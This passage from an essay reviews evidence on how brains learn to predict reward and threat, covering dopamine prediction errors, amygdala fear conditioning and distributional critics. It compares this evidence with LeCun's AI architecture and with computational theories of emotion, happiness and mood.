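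Rats don't always re-evaluate so quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly deprived of salt had to taste it again before they would perform actions that got them some. The immediate change seems to depend on a distinctive cue that the animal can approach. So a rat's planning may rely on old memories of how good an outcome was, even while its reaction to a cue is up to date. LeCun's planner would not have this limitation, because it can score every predicted state with the current evaluator.

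A shortage of sodium also changes how dopamine neurons respond to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that a salty taste lowered the activity of these neurons below its normal level in rats that had enough sodium. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives a broader theory of which parts of the brain are fixed. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and "learns from scratch", meaning it starts out like an untrained neural network or an empty memory. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia), amygdala and cerebellum.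 The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and supplies innate drives and reactions.

When a person sees a spider, fixed circuits in the brainstem may react to the small, dark, scuttling thing by raising the heart rate and making the person flinch. The cortex learns what spiders look like and where they live, and the learning part of the brain comes to predict the reaction. Later, just thinking of a spider in the shed can make the heart race. The fixed circuits only have to register what happened so that the learned predictions can be corrected, and they need no concept of a shed to do this.

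This is close to LeCun's division between a fixed intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. But Byrnes puts both of LeCun's candidates for the evaluator, the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia, on the learning side. Unlike LeCun's evaluator, the steering part produces bodily reactions as well as scores.

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis". Surveys of cell types also give it some support. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), neurons are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more of them. We would expect this if learning regions repeat a standard circuit many times and steering regions contain a special circuit for each innate job. But the evidence is indirect, because a census of cells can't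 show what the cells compute or whether experience changes them.

Other neuroscientists describe a much more interconnected system. *Metabolic regulation of synaptic plasticity in anorexia nervosa* emphasises the dense two-way connections that link the hypothalamus and brainstem with emotional and cortical regions, and concludes that the brain does not regulate metabolism in isolation. These connections are, by themselves, only a weak objection to Byrnes's theory, which also needs them because an evaluator has to receive information about the world and send its scores somewhere.

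A bigger problem is that regions on the learning side seem to do some of the steering. The amygdala's aldosterone receptors are one example. Another is the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) reports that injecting certain drugs there powerfully increases animals' motivation to eat. Hunger hormones also act directly on dopamine neurons, without going through the hypothalamus. The brain's evaluator is therefore probably spread over more places than Byrnes's map suggests. LeCun's argument can still hold, because it doesn't require all the innate standards to be in one place.

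## How the brain learns to predict reward and harm

In LeCun's design, the critic learns to predict the scores that the innate standards will give later. The best-known evidence that brains contain something similar comes from dopamine neurons, whose fibres run from the midbrain to the striatum and parts of the cortex.

### Juice, a light and a missing drop

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before the monkey had learned this, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and did not react to the juice. When a trained monkey made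 a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come.

These responses match the sign of the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), in every case:

| Event | Reward, r | Change in outlook, γV(s′) − V(s) | Error, δ | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before learning | positive | none | positive | burst |
| Light after learning | zero | rises | positive | burst |
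| Expected juice arrives | positive | falls by the same amount | zero | no change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | zero | falls | negative | dip |

The dip comes more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. To reproduce this, Schultz and colleagues represented the light in their model as a series of signals, one for each delay since it came on, each with its own learned weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how real brains keep track of such delays.

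They also reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons responded like this. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salty water in the mouth did not cause the bursts, and very few of the neurons responded to cues for something unpleasant. The classic evidence for a critic in the brain therefore comes from responses to juice, and we can learn little about fear from it.

### Faking a prediction error

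A dopamine burst that looks like a prediction error might play no part in learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with an effect called blocking. They taught rats that sugar water was available during a certain sound. After about two weeks they added a flashing light to the sound and gave the same sugar water. Rats trained this way learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and the prediction error is zero.

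Steinberg and colleagues then created an error artificially. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells produce a light-sensitive protein so that researchers can switch them on through an optical fibre. In some rats, they activated the dopamine neurons for one second whenever the expected sugar arrived. A day after training ended, they showed the rats the flashing light by itself. On the first trial, the rats stimulated when the sugar arrived spent more time at the sugar port than either rats without the protein or rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

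In further tests, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water or with nothing. Activating the dopamine neurons when the sugar was due slowed the rats' loss of interest but did not prevent it. To check whether the stimulation simply made sugar more enjoyable, they paired stimulation with one of two flavours, and the rats did not later prefer that flavour. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that other researchers have since found that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons has the effect of a negative prediction error.

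Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has also found a circuit that seems to do the subtraction. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes how the team switched on D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and then, after a short delay, went quiet. If the activity of the D1 neurons represents value, the burst carries the new value and the delayed inhibition subtracts the previous one, which gives roughly γV(s′) − V(s). The balance between the burst and the inhibition would set γ, so differences in that balance might make some animals more impatient than others.

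Untrained mice showed the same response. So although a mouse has to learn what predicts reward, its means of correcting those predictions may be innate. The psychologist Kauê Costa pointed out to Mesa that Uchida's team measured changes in the animals' facial expressions, but has yet to show that stimulating the circuit changes what they choose.

### A spread of predictions

A critic can learn the whole range of possible rewards, not only their average. AI researchers had already built critics that do this when Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, whether the brain does the same.

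The method needs only a small change to the usual learning rule. Instead of one predictor there are many, and they differ in how fast they learn from positive and negative errors. Suppose one odour always comes before 4 microlitres of water, and another comes before either 2 or 6 with equal probability. Three predictors would settle at these values:

| Predictor | Learning rate for positive errors : negative errors | Always 4 | Either 2 or 6 |
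|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral | 1 : 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 3 : 1 | 4 | 5 |

The optimistic predictor stops at 5 because its errors there are +1 half the time and −3 the other half. It weights positive errors three times as heavily, so the two adjustments cancel. The three predictions average 4 for both odours, but they differ from one another only for the gamble.

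If the brain works this way, the same drink should raise the firing of some dopamine neurons and lower that of others. Dabney and colleagues re-analysed recordings from mice that received random amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Under the standard theory, every neuron should switch from a dip in firing to a burst at the same volume. Instead, some switched between the two smallest volumes and others between the two largest. A drink of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 out of 40 neurons and lowered that of 10. The neurons with higher switching points also responded relatively more strongly to positive errors, as the alternative theory requires. Dabney and colleagues used these two properties to reconstruct the approximate range of rewards the mice had been getting.

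The odours in the table come from an experiment by Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the certain drink and the gamble, so their behaviour showed no preference. But activity recorded from nearly 14,000 neurons in the striatum differed between the two. Activity was more similar between two odours that predicted the gamble than between an odour for the gamble and one for the certain drink.

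This coding was clearest in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, where Lowet and colleagues place a "distributional critic". In their model, the D1 neurons there mainly represent the upper end of the range of rewards, and another type, the D2 neurons, mainly represent the lower end. Switching either type on or off changed the animals' licking as the model predicted.

One result from the same experiment does not fit easily with the theory that the brain uses dopamine to learn average rewards. In some mice, Lowet and colleagues destroyed dopamine neurons supplying one side of the striatum before training. Striatal neurons on that side later distinguished the gamble from the certain drink less well, but they encoded the average reward as clearly as those on the intact side. Surviving dopamine neurons or signals from elsewhere in the brain could explain this. Lowet and colleagues also mention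 the more radical possibility that the brain can learn averages without dopamine.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar spread of predictions in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. This fits LeCun's placing of the critic in the prefrontal cortex better than the mouse data do. But some theorists explain the same dopamine recordings without any code for probabilities.

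The brain probably keeps track of more than average reward. But in all these analyses, the worst outcome was a small drink or none, so they don't show whether the brain stores the range of possible *harms* in the same way. That question matters more for LeCun's remark about fear.

### A tone and a shock

Most of what neuroscientists know about learning to predict harm comes from a simple procedure. A rat hears a tone that ends with a mild shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the rat freezes when it hears the tone, and its heart rate and blood pressure change. Researchers have usually called this fear conditioning, though LeDoux now prefers "threat conditioning".

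This learning happens mainly in the lateral amygdala, where signals about the tone meet signals about the shock. At first the tone has only a weak effect on the cells there, while the shock excites them strongly. When the shock arrives while the tone's input is active, the connections that carry the tone grow stronger, and eventually the tone can excite the cells without the shock. Their output passes through the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey, which produces the freezing, and to the hypothalamus, which helps produce the changes in the body. Rats do not learn the association if a drug blocks NMDA receptors in the amygdala during training. Damage to the amygdala after training removes most of the learned freezing.

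This is close to LeCun's critic, since a built-in response to pain trains a predictor of pain. The learning also depends on surprise. The psychologist Leon Kamin found that rats that already expected a shock from one cue learned little about a second cue, an effect called blocking. Cells in the lateral amygdala respond more to a shock without warning than to one that follows a warning tone.

The match is worse for extinction, the decline in freezing when the tone is repeated without the shock. In the simplest critic, extinction erases what the agent learned by raising the tone's value from −10 back to 0, and the agent then treats the tone like one it has never heard. But a rat's freezing can return after a few weeks without more shocks. It can also return when the rat hears the tone in a different cage, or after a single shock with no tone, so the old association must have survived.

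Extinction seems to add a second memory, that the tone is safe for now and in this place. Part of the prefrontal cortex helps apply this memory by inhibiting the amygdala's output. A critic could reproduce the effect of changing cages if it learned a separate value for each combination of tone and cage. It is harder to explain why freezing returns with time alone, because no new prediction error has occurred.

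Dopamine plays some part in extinction. When an expected shock doesn't arrive, the outcome is better than predicted, so the prediction error is positive. Some dopamine neurons in rodents fire when the shock is omitted, and silencing them at that moment slows extinction. The dopamine signal that helps animals learn to expect rewards may therefore also help them stop expecting pain.

### Do reward and threat share a scale?

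Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the region at its back, can teach an animal to avoid something. Lecture slides from Princeton University list threat learning among this region's specialities. Uchida's laboratory found that dopamine fibres there in mice respond more strongly to new or intense stimuli, regardless of how much reward they bring.

Mice usually back away from an unfamiliar object and keep avoiding it. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, mice still backed away at first but did not keep avoiding the object. These neurons therefore seem to reinforce avoidance rather than start it. When the researchers activated the dopamine fibres in this region each time a mouse made one of two choices, the mice came to avoid that choice. In contrast, Steinberg's rats poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their own midbrain dopamine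 neurons.

The effect of a burst of dopamine depends on where in the brain it arrives, so a burst doesn't always signal "better than expected". This suggests that reward and threat aren't simply opposite ends of one scale.

An animal has good reasons to keep its signals for reward and harm separate. One is that a neuron that normally fires five times a second can add dozens of spikes but cannot lose more than five. Its firing rate can therefore reflect a large range of pleasant surprises, but may drop by about the same amount for a bad surprise as for a terrible one.

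Separate predictions of reward and harm also help an animal decide how to act. Suppose a water hole is worth +10 for the drink and −10 for the risk of a crocodile. On a single scale its value is 0, the same as an empty patch of sand. But an animal at the water hole should watch the surface and be ready to run, whereas on the sand it can relax. It can only tell these situations apart if it keeps its predictions of the drink and the crocodile separate for at least some purposes.

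The brain still has to combine those predictions at some point, because a very thirsty animal will take risks that a less thirsty one avoids. LeCun's cost function keeps its terms separate and combines them only when the agent compares plans. The brain could do something similar, with several predictors that feed into a common choice.

### Rival accounts of dopamine

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) argues that the standard theory has the direction of learning backwards. A conventional critic starts from a cue and learns how much reward will follow. In the paper's model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), when something important happens, the animal looks back for events that came before it more often than expected by chance.

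Suppose that 5% of the minutes in a day bring food. A light comes on at the start of 10% of all minutes, but at the start of 80% of the minutes that bring food. The difference between 80% and 10% marks the light as a possible cause. The animal can then work out how often the light leads to food:

0.8 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.4

It ends up with the forecast that a critic would have learned directly, a 40% chance of food, without ever having corrected a forecast.

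In this model, dopamine neurons signal that an important event has a causal link to a recent one. Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience. A prediction-error signal should, if anything, have shrunk as the mice learned to expect sugar in that setting. The circuit that Uchida's team found supports the standard theory, but Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival model, ANCCR, told Mesa that the circuit does not "totally rule out" his model. ANCCR also compares the value of the current state with that of the previous one.

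Other critics accept that dopamine carries prediction errors but dispute what those errors are about. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues. The rats associated each cue with whatever came next, whether a reward or another cue with no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues.

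In LeCun's terms, these results suggest that dopamine trains the world model as well as the critic. Steinberg's rats may have learned that the light predicted sugar, rather than that the light itself was good. If so, they were like Robinson and Berridge's rats, which remembered that a lever predicted salt.

Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose as a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar one. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly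 change it.

Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal measures how unexpected an *action* was. Such a signal would strengthen whatever an animal usually does in a given situation, whether or not that brings a reward. It could not by itself teach a mouse to find rewards, but it could turn a choice that had worked many times into a habit. LeCun's design also has a counterpart to this habit learning, the quick policy that learns to copy the planner.

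These findings are hard to reconcile with the threat experiments on the same part of the brain. Mice in Uchida's laboratory avoided a choice that brought extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum, whereas Greenstreet's mice became more likely to repeat such a choice. Timing may explain some of the conflict, because Greenstreet and colleagues saw this effect when they stimulated the dopamine fibres during the movement but not when they stimulated them at the outcome. The tail might also receive more than one kind of dopamine signal.

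Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that animals may improve their behaviour directly, without first learning to predict reward, and that dopamine sets how quickly they improve. In the usual equations, dopamine would then be closer to the learning rate α than to the reward prediction error δ.

Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic dopamine finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience. They add that the signals mostly fit the simple theory in tasks that a simple critic could solve, but fit less well in more complicated ones. For example, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the prediction error should be zero. Theorists can explain the rise by assuming that value increases more and more steeply near the goal. The assumption is reasonable, but a theory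 that allows so many adjustments becomes hard to refute. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it.

### What remains of the critic

This dispute may have little effect on LeCun's argument, which requires only a learned part that predicts later scores. Most of the rival accounts disagree only about how animals learn to make such predictions. Under ANCCR, the animal also ends up with a forecast. The critic in LeCun's design learns from stored memories rather than by the moment-by-moment rule that Schultz and colleagues proposed, so his design could be right even if their theory of dopamine is wrong.

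Coddington and colleagues present a more serious challenge, since an animal that learned actions directly would have less need for a critic. But even if they are right about dopamine, some neurons in the striatum track expected reward, and some cells in the amygdala come to respond to a tone because it has preceded a shock. This evidence supports the view that mammals have learned predictors of both reward and harm.

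It is much less likely that animal brains have a single critic that produces a single number. The striatum seems to represent a range of rewards, and the amygdala can learn about a threat without converting it into the same units as food. LeCun could accommodate this by giving his critic more terms. The amygdala's effect on the body would be harder to accommodate, because in his design a forecast of harm only raises the cost of a plan. In a rat, the amygdala's forecast makes the animal freeze and changes its heartbeat without any need for a plan.

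## From prediction to emotion: what the signals explain and what they leave out

Mammals learn to predict reward and harm, but LeCun's account also requires those predictions to be emotions, or at least to cause them. Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues have tried to make this connection by matching particular emotions to quantities in reinforcement learning.

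### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, identify hope and fear with the value of the agent's current state, V(s). A positive value is hope and a negative one is fear, so their fear is the output of LeCun's critic with the sign reversed. Joy and distress are a version of the prediction error:

J = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) × (1 − P)

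P is the probability that the agent's action would take it from s to s′, so an almost certain event produces hardly any joy or distress. When a trained rat hears a tone that predicts a shock, the sudden fall in value would be distress, and the low value that lasts until the shock would be fear.

Suppose an agent opens a box that may contain food worth 10, and already knows the odds:

| Chance of food | Hope before opening, V | Joy if there is food | Distress if there is none |
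|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 8.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 | −8.1 |

The odds enter this calculation twice, once in V and once in P. Ordinary prediction errors average out to zero once the agent knows the odds, but these signals don't. The 10% box produces an average of 0.72 units of joy, and the 90% box an average of 0.72 units of distress. This might describe how people feel about lottery tickets, but it seems implausible that a bus that usually comes on time would cause distress on average.

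Jacobs and colleagues tested the equations on a simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, much as infants show distress and pleasure in their first months and fear at around seven or eight months. Joy faded when a reward was repeated, and fear faded when the harm stopped. More randomness in the task made joy and distress stronger. The researchers could not confirm a prediction from psychology that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy or distress more intense.

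Most of these successes follow from the equations. If all values start at zero, the agent can't produce hope or fear signals until a prediction error changes one of those values, so joy or distress has to come first. A signal based on surprise must also fade as the surprise does. The simulations therefore show that the labels are consistent with some facts about emotion, but not that the labels are right.

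In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens acknowledges that the same concept can be matched to different signals. An agent's sense of control, for example, could be the difference in value between its present situation and the next, or between the best and worst situations it could move to. He finds both definitions equally plausible. He wants psychologists and computer scientists to agree on benchmark tasks, and on how an emotion should behave in each, before anyone labels a signal as that emotion.

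Broekens also accepts that emotion might be only a by-product of learning. In that case the labels would not make a robot more intelligent, but they would still be useful, because people could understand the robot better if its frightened face reflected something in its learning.

### Suffering as an error signal

Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, makes a bolder claim from similar materials. Hyvärinen (2024), in *Painful intelligence*, argues that a really intelligent AI would necessarily suffer, more or less as people do. He traces most suffering to frustration, which the book's fifth chapter, *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, defines as a "reward loss":

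reward loss = expected reward − obtained reward

If the agent gets more than it expected, the loss is zero. Hyvärinen also counts bad news about the future as frustration, for example when a cleaning robot heading for a very dusty room finds the door locked.

Broekens and his colleagues treat a low value as an emotion in itself. Hyvärinen thinks a low value is not enough for frustration, because there is no obvious standard for what counts as low. The agent's own expectation provides a standard, but it also makes the agent impossible to satisfy, since a run of good luck raises its expectations and the return to normal then feels like a loss.

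Hyvärinen sums up the theory in an informal equation. Frustration equals the perceived reward loss multiplied by the agent's certainty about it, the agent's attention to it, and the number of times the agent perceives or replays the event. Someone who replays a small humiliation forty times can therefore suffer more than someone who has a large loss and forgets it.

He argues that suffering is necessary because learning requires error signals, and no agent can avoid errors in a world too complex for its data and computing power. The argument is convincing about errors, but it extends to suffering only because he defines suffering broadly, with conscious feeling as just one part of it. By that definition, a program learning noughts and crosses would suffer slightly whenever it lost unexpectedly.

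In the tenth chapter of his book, *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, Hyvärinen adopts Herbert Simon's idea from the 1960s that an emotion is an alarm that interrupts whatever else the system is doing. A pedestrian who sees a car coming fast stops thinking about dinner, attends only to the car and jumps out of the way. An agent can detect a threat without setting off this alarm, so on Hyvärinen's view, as on Goldenberg and Gross's, predicting a bad outcome is not enough for fear.

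Reward loss also leaves out some ordinary unpleasantness. A headache that arrives exactly when expected involves no loss, but it still hurts. Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, deal with cases like this by giving different emotions different jobs:

| What the agent is doing | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an outcome | pleasure | pain |
| Learning to predict outcomes | happiness | sadness |
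| Using outcomes to guide its own actions | contentment | frustration |
| Using outcomes to influence the actions of others | gratitude | anger |
| Planning for uncertain outcomes | desire, hope | fear, anxiety |

The expected headache would then cause pain but not sadness, because in LeCun's design pain comes from the intrinsic cost and sadness from the critic's training. Fear would come from planning, and only when the outcome is uncertain, a condition that LeCun stated in 2019 and dropped in 2022.

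### Happiness in a gambling game

Simulated agents can't report how they feel, but people can. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. This equation fitted their answers best:

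Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain amount, if the person chose it. EV is the average payoff of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w differ from person to person. The forgetting factor γ reduces the influence of past events, whereas the discount factor in the definition of value reduces the influence of future rewards. The average γ was 0.61, so a win five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now.

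The weight on the prediction error was larger than the weight on the expected payoff. Together, the two terms for one gamble come to

w₂EV + w₃(reward − EV) = w₃ × reward − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

so for a given result, people are happier if they expected less. Rutledge and colleagues illustrate this with a delayed flight. Suppose that w₂ is 3 and w₃ is 5 for each hour, and an airline announces that a flight will be either one hour late or six, with equal probability. The expected delay is 3.5 hours, which costs each passenger 10.5 points of happiness. When the delay turns out to be one hour, the good surprise of 2.5 hours adds 12.5 points. The passengers end up 2 points happier than if the flight had been on time and nobody had said anything.

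On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51 during the experiment, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made people happier even when they never learned the result. This looks like the hope in Broekens's mapping. The researchers then put a shorter game in a phone app, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. When the researchers divided the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group. The replication catalogue FORRT lists one later attempt to repeat the work, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* by Vanhasbroeck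 and colleagues (2021), and records it as successful.

The effect of expectations in the equation might itself come from prediction errors, because being offered an unusually good gamble is a pleasant surprise. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports later experiments that accounted for surprises over whole blocks of trials as well as single ones. Expectations and outcomes had a negligible effect of their own. The "hope" in the earlier data may therefore have been a form of joy at being offered a good gamble.

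Joy doesn't quite match the ordinary reward prediction error either. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The game showed a random prize for each car, but players had to learn from experience how often each car won. Their reported happiness depended on whether a win or loss was surprising. The size of the prize, which the ordinary reward prediction error includes, added little.

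Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness depends on whatever is useful for learning, which in this game meant the odds and not the random prizes. But happiness did not always change when learning did. When the better car changed every 20 races, people relied more on recent results to choose a car, while their happiness depended on past races as much as before.

People can also make errors in predicting their own feelings. *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people learned about a partner in a social game. One brain response mostly tracked errors in predicting reward. Another more consistently tracked errors in predicting feelings, and was linked to people's next choices. Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion and prediction errors*, caution that in related data, how people felt about an outcome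 predicted their behaviour without the emotion prediction error. Either way, feelings seem to carry information that the reward error lacks.

### Exam grades

Winning a few pounds in a laboratory matters little to most people, so William Villano and colleagues studied students waiting for their grades in an introductory psychology course (*The highs and lows of expectation in the real world*, University of Miami, 2020). They texted the students before the grades came out and for several hours afterwards, asking what grade they expected and how happy, anxious or sad they felt. The difference between the expected and actual grade predicted the students' emotions much better than the grade itself did. Bad feelings after a disappointment also lasted longer than good feelings after a pleasant surprise.

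The study is less tightly controlled than the gambling game because researchers can't assign exam grades at random, but it shows that a similar pattern holds when people care about the result. The size and sign of a single prediction error don't explain why a negative error affects a student for longer than a positive one.

Villano and Heller (2024), in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, repeated the approach with 687 people, a third of whom met a standard questionnaire's threshold for depression. Among people with more symptoms, mood improved less when grades were better than expected. Their reactions to bad surprises, and to the grades themselves, were no different from other people's. This is hard to explain if joy and distress are opposite directions on one scale and a single sensitivity determines how strongly a person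 reacts in both.

### Mood

A mood lasts longer than the reaction to one event. The happiness equation already behaves like a mood, because it adds up recent surprises and gives older ones less weight. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood tracks whether rewards are generally getting better or worse, and that this helps an animal learn.

In their example, an animal has learned how much fruit to expect from each tree. After good rain, all the trees bear more. A learner without moods has to discover this one tree at a time. But if several good surprises improve the animal's mood, the next fruit seems better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

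In a simple version of the idea, mood m is a running average that moves part of the way towards each new prediction error:

m ← m + η(δ − m)

The animal then perceives a reward r as r + fm, where f sets how much mood colours it. Suppose the animal expects 4 fruits from every tree and each tree now has 8. With η, f and the learning rate all at 0.5, its first visits go like this:

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Reward as perceived | Prediction error | New expectation | New expectation without mood |
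|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Third | 3.5 | 9.75 | 5.75 | 6.9 | 6 |

The animal's expectations get more accurate with each new tree, and it doesn't have to work out that rain has fallen. But the shortcut is risky. If f were 1 instead of 0.5, mood would rise by 2 at every new tree without levelling off, and the animal's expectations would soon be far too high. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a similar cycle, in which good moods raise expectations too much and the resulting disappointments cause bad moods, might contribute to bipolar disorder.

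These signals also suggest how depression could develop. Someone who learns too little from bad surprises will keep expecting too much and keep being disappointed. The optimistic predictor that Dabney and colleagues described would have this problem, because it predicts a higher reward from a gamble than the gamble pays on average.

Eldar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which mood affected what people learned. Participants played two sets of slot machines with similar odds, and in between they won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who won the $7 later preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, while those who lost it preferred the first. This supports the claim that mood changes the apparent worth of rewards, though here it made people's judgements worse. Mood should help learning only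 where rewards rise and fall together.

### LeDoux, Barrett and the missing feeling

LeDoux would accept much of this as an account of learning and defence, but not of fear. In his view, the amygdala can set off the whole defensive response without producing a feeling. Conscious fear also requires the cortex to combine information about the threat and the state of the body with memories and the knowledge that the danger is to oneself. He also thinks people can fear something abstract, such as a meaningless life, without reacting defensively.

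Rutledge and colleagues' brain scans fit this division fairly well. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed the gambles and predicted later happiness, but no longer did so when people judged how happy they were. At that point, activity in the right anterior insula, a part of the cortex involved in sensing the body, matched their answers. The researchers also tested whether the striatum carried the effect of the gambles through to happiness. They found no significant evidence that it did, but suspect it would in a task where people had something to learn.

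The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also emphasises prediction, but in her theory the brain mainly predicts the body's needs and upcoming sensations. Bodily sensations give rise to affect, a simple feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. Affect becomes an emotion when the brain interprets it using a learned concept. The same pounding heart can be felt as fear on an aeroplane and as excitement at a concert. Barrett denies that fear has its own brain circuit or a fixed pattern in the body, and holds that people with different concepts have different emotions.

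If Barrett is right, the happiness slider measured affect, and a negative V(s) is at most an ingredient of fear. An agent would also need a concept of fear. Language models learn such concepts from text, which is one reason to look at them. Barrett can answer the objection that a mouse runs from the first looming shadow it sees by saying, as LeDoux does, that the mouse has a defensive reaction and that we shouldn't assume it has an emotion.

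Neither theory weakens LeCun's claim about functional emotion much. But Barrett's challenge goes further than LeDoux's objection to the word "fear", because in her theory an agent with LeCun's evaluator and critic could have good and bad states without any of them being fear.

### Fear and anger

Appraisal theorists, such as the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They hold that an emotion depends on several judgements about a situation: whether it helps or harms one's goals, but also whether it is new, who caused it, how certain the outcome is, and what one can do about it.

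A value V(s) of −10 could stand for situations that produce different emotions. A landslide above the road is frightening. A man about to throw somebody's bicycle into a canal is more likely to make its owner angry, particularly if the man is small. If the owner had left the bicycle at the edge and the wind were about to blow it in, they would be annoyed with themselves. Broekens's mapping classes all three as fear.

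An agent could still act sensibly in each case, because it can score its possible actions separately. Running would score best under the landslide, and shouting would score best at the canal. So the difference between fear and anger shows that a low value can't be the same thing as fear, but not that an agent needs more than values to choose well.

Broekens concedes part of this, saying that anger, pride and shame are harder to model because they require a concept of agency, which reinforcement learning agents don't inherently have. Hyvärinen also leaves anger aside, because he thinks explaining it requires game theory. In his account, an animal that visibly loses its temper when attacked makes a believable threat to retaliate, which may deter attackers.

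Other defenders reply that reward and punishment can explain more than one dimension if the theory treats them in more detail. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which presents the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, distinguishes emotions by whether a reward or punishment arrives or fails to arrive, its strength and kind, and whether the animal can do anything about it. In another review, *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls says that a missing reward might produce anger when the animal can respond actively. A stimulus can also predict both a reward and a punishment, which allows for conflict and guilt.

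*A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* takes the idea furthest, reporting that an agent in a standard reinforcement learning task learned a full range of recognisable functional emotions from signals such as reward and predicted value. But recognising a pattern as anger doesn't show that it works like anger, and Broekens's worry about labels applies here too.

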